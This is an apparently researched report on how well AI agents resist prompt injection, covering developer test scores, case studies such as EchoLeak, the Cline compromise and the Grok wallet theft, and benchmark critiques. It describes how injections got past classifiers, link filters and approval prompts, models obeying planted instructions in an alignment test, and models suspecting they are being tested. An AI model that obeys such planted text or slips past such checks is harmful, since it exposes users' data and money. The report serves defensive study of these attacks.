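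The number of attempts can change how far apart two models appear. Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 with one attempt and 10 times as vulnerable with 15 attempts. With enough attempts, the gap would shrink further if both models had weaknesses in the same scenarios.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can also underestimate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure and does better on later attempts. The Gray Swan results don't include this effect because the attacks were fixed. An attacker who keeps rephrasing one bad idea, however, may gain very little from extra attempts.

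The relevant success rate depends on the attack. Someone determined to rob a particular company may try hundreds of times, so the rate after many attempts matters. For a spammer who sends one injection to 10,000 people, the relevant figure is the single-attempt rate. A rate of 0.2% would still produce about 20 victims if every recipient's agent read the message and was as vulnerable as Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test.

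### Training models against injections

The most direct way to improve these scores is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model during training to teach it to resist. People can write the attacks, but OpenAI found this too slow. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) calls the lack of scalable red-teaming a bottleneck and presents GPT-Red as a way around it.

Like the attackers in CoER and CoDeL, GPT-Red was trained through self-play, attacking models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training to make new models more resistant to attacks, while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate work.

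Astra resisted prompt injection much better than Sol in these tests. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. For Gray Swan's human-made attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The two improvements are measured on different scales, but CoER's training also helped much less against an outside attacker than against its own attacker. Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than injections in general. OpenAI's tests for jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help) guard against this problem by including attackers that the company kept out of training. The card describes no such precaution for the GPT-Red injection tests, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence of general resistance.

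Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from adversarial training. Astra is more capable than Sol and differs from it in other ways. The safeguards on the Astra version that Gray Swan tested may also have blocked some attacks. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with GPT-Red's attacks would isolate the effect of that training.

The GPT-5.6 models ranked differently on two tests, which is another reason not to rely on a single one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, after an update in August, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, the fastest model. In July, Sol had been the most resistant of the three to Gray Swan's attacks. The August update may have changed the models, but the order could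 also depend on who wrote the attacks.

Direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reports 99.99% resistance for Astra and considers this test saturated, meaning scores are too close to perfect to distinguish between models. Indirect attacks remain harder to resist, which a developer could hide by quoting a single combined figure that includes many direct attacks.

Google also trains its models against attacks. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on how the company had hardened Gemini 2.5. A month later, Google (2025) described how it combines this kind of training with other protections for Gemini in its office software and the Gemini app. Both posts are more than a year old, so they are evidence of Google's methods but not of how well its current models resist injections.

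### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes have less reason than developers to present a model favourably, and some of their staff specialise in breaking into software. In July 2025, CAISI, the US institute that helped run the Arena, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browsed the web and used a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the testers understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version.

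They found two ordinary software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They combined these with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

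The 50% is the success rate of one attack that experts built against one product, so it isn't comparable with the averages in the system cards. It is also more than a year old. But testing the model alone would have missed this attack, because it also required flaws in the surrounding software. Testers who examined only the software might have dismissed those flaws as harmless, as CAISI first did.

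The institutes have also helped with standard tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a Gray Swan evaluation done with the UK AI Security Institute. On 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic then replaced this benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it. Gray Swan and both institutes helped build the replacement, the set of 1,130 attacks on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%.

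This involvement makes the benchmark more credible than one Anthropic built alone, but it doesn't make the test independent, and Anthropic still decided how to present the results.

### Why the choice of test matters

OpenAI has changed its injection tests several times in 2026, which makes its progress hard to follow. Its April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and services such as a mailbox. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on connectors in June but 0.910 on function calling, in which the model requests tools. By September, OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models had saturated them.

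This is a good reason for connectors, but a less convincing one for function calling if Sol was still failing about 9% of the time in June. Later models may have stopped failing, or the remaining failures may have come from faults in the test. Astra's score would have helped settle this, because readers could have compared it with Sol's.

Replacing easy tests is still better than keeping them, because a near-perfect score on an old test can give false reassurance. Ideally, developers would report results from the old and new tests side by side for at least one model generation. OpenAI effectively did this for the GPT-Red and Gray Swan tests by giving scores for both Sol and Astra.

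Developers report some tests of obedience to planted text under headings other than prompt injection. In the alignment section of Astra's card, OpenAI describes a browsing task in which the agent could find a simulated message board with instructions encouraging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed them.

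This is close to an indirect injection test, but Sol failed 52% of the time, compared with 3.77% on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the task to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave in ordinary use. It does show that a model can fail far more often on one set of planted instructions than on another.

The scores also don't measure how much less useful a model becomes to the user when it resists injections. OpenAI's card gives no utility figure alongside its injection results. Astra is clearly capable of difficult work, but it might still refuse to follow a legitimate to-do list, and neither injection score would show this.

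OpenAI lists only actions as harmful outcomes for the Gray Swan test, such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments, so the scores don't cover false summaries. The scores are also weak evidence that a model resists forged data fields like those of Choi and colleagues.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, because most of the attacks are private. An exception is xAI (2026), which reported a success rate of 0.33 for Grok 4.20 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that anyone can run. That is a poor result for a 2026 model on a test this old. However, xAI published it and readers can check it, which they can't do when a developer reports only private tests.

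A further complication is that newer models are better at recognising tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2, released in November, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes a similar increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

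Neither finding comes from an injection test. A model that suspects it is being tested might look more carefully for planted instructions than it would in a real inbox, so the test would overstate its resistance. Developers could check this by placing the same injections in obviously artificial tasks and in copies of real ones, then comparing how often the model resists them in each.

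## Attacks on shipping products and on the open web

In real use, nobody controls who attacks an agent or counts how often the attacks fail, so the evidence comes from individual cases. They fall into three groups, which headlines often confuse:

- **Demonstrations.** Researchers attack a released product and show that an injection can work on it. Nobody outside the research has lost anything.
- **Attempts found in the wild.** Somebody has planted an injection where agents may read it. This doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.
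- **Confirmed harm.** An injection has worked against someone who never agreed to a test, and there is good evidence of the damage.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented demonstration of an attack on a shipping product. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats and passing relevant passages to a language model. Researchers at Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, found that a stranger could obtain private data from an employee's Copilot session by sending that employee one email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how several weaknesses combined to make this possible.

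Copilot reads an email only if it seems relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many workplace topics and repeated the attack under each one. Once Copilot had retrieved part of the email, the attack still had to get past four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious instructions away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
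| Link removal | Delete outside links and images from Copilot's answers | The software missed some less common ways of writing them |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch pages from other servers |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents Copilot used | The email told its reader not to mention it |

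The injection made the model put private data into the address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and the Teams service passed the request, including the data, to the attacker's server. Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. They did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

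The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia doesn't report how often the attack worked.

Aim Labs also found two less convenient routes, one that required the employee to click a link and one that required them to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. Blocking the Teams service alone would have left both open. All three routes depended on the faulty link removal, so fixing it would have stopped them all, at least until someone found another way to write a link that got past it.

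According to Willison (2025), the more basic problem is that Copilot combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar leaks in a dozen other products. The safeguards were meant to make this combination safe without removing any part of it.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. A copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists it as fully mitigated by Microsoft and not exploited. Customers didn't have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Ravia doesn't say which of the weaknesses the patch closed.

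Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it was best placed to look for traces of an attack, but outsiders can't easily check its conclusion. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the flaw a "real-world" exploit in its title. The flaw was in a real product, but there are no known victims.

In March 2026, after the patch, Microsoft disclosed another flaw of this type in Copilot that could let an attacker obtain private information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists it as fixed and not exploited, with a severity of 7.1. Unlike EchoLeak, it required some action by the user.

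### Approval prompts in the 2026 demonstrations

Three demonstrations from 2026 show further ways in which approval prompts can fail to protect users.

The first attack was on Manus, an agent that can run code and connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests by the security company Salt Labs. When the researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction, Manus started to follow it, but a security check stopped the action and Manus told the user. The researchers then disguised a short program in an obscure form of JavaScript. Manus ran the program while trying to decode it, and the user was warned only afterwards.

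The developers have since fixed this flaw. The test showed that a stranger's email could run code on the server where Manus works, but not what an attacker could have stolen, because the researchers' program was harmless. It also showed that warning the user is not enough to prevent harm. The software has to wait for the user's approval before it runs anything, including code that the agent executes by mistake while decoding it.

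Users can also turn approval off. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the assistant didn't check whether the click was real. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. They rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

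The attacker forged a click instead of planting text, so this wasn't a prompt injection. The attack also required an extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to arrange than sending an email. But the change in rating shows how much of the product's security depended on a setting that users could turn off for convenience.

Approval does not help against an attack that consists of what the agent tells the user. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes such an attack on the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The researchers sent a customer €0.02 and put an injection in the description of the transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show them a personalised phishing message.

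The assistant didn't have to move money or call a sensitive tool, so the customer had nothing to approve. People are also more likely to trust a message in their own bank's app than one from a stranger. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security company that helped Bunq fix the problem, so their report also advertises its services. They describe a test and mention no theft from a customer.

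### Injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published separate studies of prompt injections on public websites. Both found attempts, but neither documented a victim.

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages a month, mostly from static English-language sites. Its researchers first searched for phrases common in injections. Most of the matches were harmless, often from articles explaining prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess what the suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed the results.

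Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete files from the user's computer. They were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner. Google thought the file-deletion example it published was unlikely to work. It didn't find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests attackers weren't yet using them at scale on these sites.

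Google reports that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is weak evidence of how fast the threat is growing. Google doesn't give the totals, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each monthly archive. If the archive grew from 2.2 billion to 2.9 billion pages, the count would rise by 32% even if injections were no more common.

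Forcepoint's much smaller study, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten examples. The table groups them by what each was meant to make an agent do.

| Aim of the text | Examples |
|---|---|
| Send a payment or donation | 2 |
| Promote the site or its author | 2 |
| Make the agent refuse to answer | 2 |
| Delete files | 1 |
| Reveal a secret key | 1 |
| Open an administrator's page | 1 |
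| Change the agent's answer, possibly as a test | 1 |

Most of the attackers hid the text with ordinary web design techniques, such as making it tiny or transparent or putting it in parts of the code that browsers don't display. The file-deletion command, however, was visible. One payment example was more carefully prepared, with a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer.

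Sewani calls everyone who wrote these payloads an attacker, but some of them were probably joking or protecting their own sites. One asked AI systems to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. Another claimed that copyright law prevented the assistant from answering, and asked it to write a poem about corn instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also describes several examples as fairly innocuous.

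Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent taking a real-world action, but his evidence is the text on the pages, and he doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. He also argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. It may, but people could also have copied a joke or a well-known example. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two studies, concludes that neither found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

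Other companies have found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that it had found injections on live websites. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, these included the first observed attempt to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

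Unit 42's own article also shows why attacks are hard to count. It starts with a message telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A simple search for text addressed to AI agents could count this warning as an attack.

### Criminal tools

By the summer of 2026, criminals were advertising software for writing injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July, describes tools that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The tools were for sale on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month.

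The calendar tool can work even if the victim doesn't accept the invitation. In Proofpoint's example, the mail program automatically added the meeting to the victim's calendar, where an assistant might read it while summarising the day. The injection was disguised as an agenda and contained instructions for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete those instructions. Sellers were also planning to hide injections in online adverts, which could place the injections on otherwise legitimate sites.

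These tools don't have to work well to find buyers. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text hidden in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. But the file also shows a weakness in ordinary security software. It contained only text, with no conventional malware, and none of the antivirus scanners on the file-checking service VirusTotal flagged it.

Proofpoint suggests that most criminals still attack people because this works well enough, and states that most reporting on prompt injection comes from researchers, not from attacks in the wild. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still relied on the July findings and noted that Proofpoint hadn't established wide exploitation. The sale of these tools therefore shows that criminals are interested in injection, but not that they are making money from it.

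A more direct sign of criminal use came in the autumn. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents treat files with this name as standing instructions for working in a folder. This one looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user logged in.

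This was an attempt in the wild, which the researchers say they stopped before it did any meaningful damage. They don't know how the file arrived, but suspect the browser downloaded it automatically from a compromised site. They later reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The researchers argue that the developers have nothing to patch because the agents are designed to follow such files. That seems too generous, since an agent could ask before following a file that its user didn't write. For now, the researchers advise users not to start agents in the Downloads folder, to keep approval prompts on, and to keep using the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach on the computer.

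### Cases with victims

Two cases from the first half of 2026 involved real damage. The first affected Cline, a popular AI coding tool whose developers used Claude Code to sort its GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests. The title of each new issue went into the agent's prompt, and anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue.

Willison (2026) points out that Cline let its agent run commands and write files whenever a user opened an issue. There was no approval prompt to stop a malicious command. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that an attacker could hide an instruction in the issue's title. In *Clinejection*, Khan explains that the agent's workflow had few permissions on GitHub and directly exposed only one secret, but that an attacker could use it to reach something more valuable.

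Khan published his findings on 9 February after Cline did not respond to his private report. On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that this version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), traced the attacker's first access to an injection in an issue title. The attacker may have learned of the weakness from Khan's post or found it separately.

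The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of affected machines may be lower than the 4,000 in the headline, because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline then released a corrected version and revoked the token.

Cline describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project and says the attacker delivered no malicious code. But users hadn't agreed to install an agent with full access to their computers, and the attacker could have installed malware the same way. Most victims had no connection to the agent that read the injection, beyond installing an update from a company that used it.

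The second case was a theft of cryptocurrency in May 2026. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X that controlled a digital wallet run by a service called Bankr. Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, watches X for commands to move money. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker reportedly posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

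OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000–200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports Bankr's statement that about 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute, which would leave roughly $30,000–40,000 outstanding. The attacker also sent the wallet a digital collectible, which BeInCrypto says enabled transfers.

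The transfer is better documented than the injection because the attacker's original message was deleted before CryptoSlate could examine it. The injection is also unusual because the attacker wrote to Grok directly, and only Bankrbot received the instruction from a third party. Translating Morse code is harmless in itself. The money moved because Bankrbot accepted anything Grok posted in the right format as a command, without checking whether anyone entitled to the money wanted the transfer.

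Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports a larger loss in June. ChatGPT gave a man a link to a fake site, where he connected his wallet and approved unlimited spending, which let the fraudsters take about $2.1 million in cryptocurrency. This isn't a confirmed injection, because there is no evidence that anyone planted an instruction for ChatGPT to read. ChatGPT may simply have found the fake site and treated it as the real one.

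### What the record misses

The web studies don't cover many of the places where an attacker would put an injection. Common Crawl doesn't include private email, company files or bank transfers, which were the channels in the EchoLeak and Bunq demonstrations. It also leaves out most social media, so Google's study would have missed the attack on Grok's wallet. Its pages are mostly static, so it is a poor source for finding injections in adverts that load when someone visits a site.

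According to figures from the security company Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's article on Manus, 36% of consumers have given AI agents access to their email and 29% to their cloud storage. An attacker who can reach agents through these private channels has little reason to leave an injection on a public page and wait for an agent to find it.

Even on public pages, the scans start by searching for known phrases, so they are most likely to find text copied from famous examples, including by pranksters, and to miss attacks with new wording. The EchoLeak email avoided any mention of AI, and agent data injection uses forged facts that may contain no instruction. The April studies may therefore have found crude methods partly because those were easier for their searches to detect.

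Victims may not notice an attack. EchoLeak could keep the malicious email out of Copilot's list of sources, and the calendar injection Proofpoint found included an instruction to delete the evidence. In most of the staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex, the agent also finished the user's task, so nothing would have seemed wrong. If stolen data turns up months later, the victim may blame a stolen password, especially if nobody kept a record of what the agent read.

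Companies that do discover an attack may keep it quiet to protect their reputation. The two confirmed cases were unusually hard to hide because Cline's unauthorised version was on a public download site and the payment from Grok's wallet was on a public blockchain. A theft of documents through a company's email assistant would leave no public trace.

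## Whether laboratory results predict resistance in deployment

Nobody knows how often injections succeed against agents in ordinary use, so researchers can't check a laboratory attack success rate (ASR) against a field rate. They can still identify which features of a test raise or lower the ASR, and change the test environment to see whether the result holds.

### Errors in both directions

Many tests make the attacker's job easier than it would be in deployment. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could read the user's conversation, and the organisers had developers switch off their filters. Benchmarks also tend to put the injection where the agent is sure to look. AgentDojo lets the attacker write in the main text of an innocent owner's personal website. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this unrealistic in *AgentDyn*, because a stranger could at most buy an advert on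 such a page.

Other features make attacks harder than they would be in deployment. Most benchmark tasks take only a few tool calls, and their users say precisely what they want, which Ma and colleagues found makes attacks less likely to succeed. The attacks are also often fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect of repeated, adaptive attempts on agents that browse the web. The researchers ran 1,024 tasks with the original injections, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, adapting the injection until one worked. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded for five of the seven agents.

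| Model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |

Testing with fixed injections gave the wrong ranking of the models and a wrong estimate of the risk. GPT-5.5 looked four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 in those tests, but adaptive attackers succeeded on twice as many tasks against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5.

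The higher figures don't measure rates in deployment either. In the test, the attacker learned from a checker as soon as an attempt had worked, while a real attacker often learns nothing from a failure. Repeated attempts also leave traces, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

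Faults in the test software can move a score in either direction too. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 injections never reached the data the agent was reading, although the benchmark counted every case as an attack. The benchmark also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent called the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using that tool for the user's own task. Scoring 258 recorded runs this way gave an ASR of 21.7%, which fell to 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent had asked the tool to do. This is one researcher's audit of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such faults are, but readers could not have detected them from the published percentages.

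### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues released AgentDyn in February 2026 to test whether defences that do well on AgentDojo also work on less predictable tasks. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

All 60 user tasks in AgentDyn require a change of plan, and each includes a harmless outside instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a bank may refuse a payment until the agent fetches a one-time code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result could not finish these tasks. The tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, averaging 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications rather than 3.5 steps across 1.4. Pairing the user tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 cases, and the main attack is the same note that AgentDojo uses.

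Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to resist injections, had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Its utility under attack fell from about 80% to 53.4%. At the AgentDojo rate, about 11 attacks would have succeeded in 560 cases, but about 50 did on AgentDyn.

Most of the other defences kept their ASR low but stopped the agent from working. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

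| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
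| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tool filter reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5% on AgentDojo by withholding tools the task didn't seem to need. On AgentDyn, it withheld tools that the agent needed later, such as the tool for reading email when the bank sent a code. CaMeL failed for a similar reason, because it writes the whole program before the agent has read anything. Progent can update its rules during the run, but with more than 30 tools it often set them wrongly, and the errors built up until it blocked almost everything useful.

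PIGuard and ProtectAI flagged the harmless instructions as attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did so less often, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the entire tool result, including the information the user's task required.

These zero and near-zero attack success rates are weak evidence of security when the defence leaves the agent barely able to work. A company that installed such a defence would probably switch it off within days, leaving its agents as vulnerable as before.

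Attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded 37.8% of the time on AgentDyn, less than the 47.7% that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on AgentDojo in 2024. AgentDyn therefore doesn't show that real environments are always more dangerous than AgentDojo. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often on tasks of about six steps and less often on longer ones, perhaps because the agent often lost track of the task before it could do what the attacker wanted.

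Li and colleagues also changed several things at once, including the tasks, the number of tools and the places where an attacker can write, so it's unclear which change raised Meta SecAlign's attack success rate. Because agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, the researchers also told them to finish every task without asking, which probably helped the attacker. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 often stopped attacks by asking the user for details, and a real product would usually let it ask.

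AgentDyn's attacks are also weak by current standards, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The standard note succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 5.0% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. Attacks the researchers wrote by hand for each setting succeeded in only 5.6% and 3.0% of cases, respectively. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence about how much useful work a defence blocks than about how secure the newest models are.

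### Small models and multi-step tool use

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) kept AgentDojo's banking tasks but used different attacks, models and defences. The researchers ran four kinds of attack on nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The agent called the attacker's tool in 82% to 100% of the 576 cases, depending on the model.

They then tested six defences on three of the models, including spotlighting, a keyword filter and a second model acting as judge. None reduced the rate by more than about half a percentage point. All six raised it on Qwen3-14B, from 81.9% with no defence to between 83.0% and 88.7%. The smallest increase was 6 cases out of 576, which could be chance. The largest was 39 cases, with spotlighting.

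Repeating the user's request cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from about half to 28%, but it was among the defences that failed on small open models. A developer who adopted this defence because of the GPT-4o result, but built on a small open model, would have had no protection from it.

In 89% to 100% of the hijacked runs that Zhu and colleagues report, depending on the model, the agent called the attacker's tool in the step right after it read the injection. They present their results as evidence about agents that work in several steps, but the study has no one-step version for comparison, so it doesn't show that having more steps made the agents more vulnerable.

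The rates may also be somewhat high. Zhu and colleagues define a hijack by which tool the agent calls as a result of the injection, without mentioning the arguments. In a bank, the attacker and the user often want the agent to use the same payment tool, and Shaw found the largest scoring errors in that situation.

### Different software around the same model

Most published scores are for a model, but people use models inside products, and the surrounding software can change the result. *ClawSafety*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent programs. One was OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' computers. In the tests, an attacker could plant text in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page.

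| Agent software | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the model and the software together. That is probably right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The benchmark has 40 cases for each channel, but several of the NemoClaw and Nanobot percentages, such as 58.3% and 33.3%, don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 40. They all correspond to whole numbers out of 24, so the researchers may have tested those two programs on a smaller mix of cases. Even with all 120 cases, an overall gap of 8.6 percentage points could be due to chance.

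*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same Claude Opus model on the same malicious code repository in two coding agents. The model detected the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to respond to signs of an attack, whereas Copilot CLI runs the command and reports afterwards. On a variant of the attack, Copilot CLI did better because its system message puts more emphasis on security. Neither product was safer in both tests, so a buyer can't adjust a model's score by a fixed amount to account for the software.

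A single design decision in the software can also matter more than the model's training. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. Across 169 attacks, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks through group chats succeeded every time on all five models. The researchers found in the code that OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, which gave the models little basis for treating them as untrusted.

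Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6 came from group chats. Without group chats, its ASR would have been 3 out of 154, or 1.9%. Which rate applies to a user, this one or the overall ASR, depends mainly on whether the agent is in any group chats.

The laboratory results don't predict one another well either. AgentDojo's note succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.1% of cases in Jiang and colleagues' tests and in 5.0% on AgentDyn. In ClawSafety, attacks on the same model succeeded 75.0% of the time, and 60.0% even when the attacker controlled only a web page. Wei and colleagues had refined these attacks against leading models and placed them after more than 40 turns of ordinary work. Rates this far apart give no reason to expect that any one of them will match the rate in a real office.

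### Approval, updates and suspicion of being tested

Tests also tend to leave out the person who approves an agent's actions, or to assume that this person never makes a mistake. AgentDyn told agents not to ask the user. Zhao and colleagues used LivePI to test a defence that either blocks suspicious calls or sends them to a person for review. They report an attack success rate of 0% with GPT-5.3-Codex, but they count every call sent for review as stopped. If the software blocked half of the harmful calls and a tired reviewer approved a fifth of the rest, one harmful call in ten would go through.

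How tired the reviewer gets depends on how many tool calls they have to check. On ordinary tasks, this defence sent only 8 of 899 calls for review, which few people would find tiring. Zhao and colleagues expect more interruptions in companies with more sensitive data. They also wrote the rules with LivePI's attacks in mind, so the defence would probably miss more malicious calls from unfamiliar attacks.

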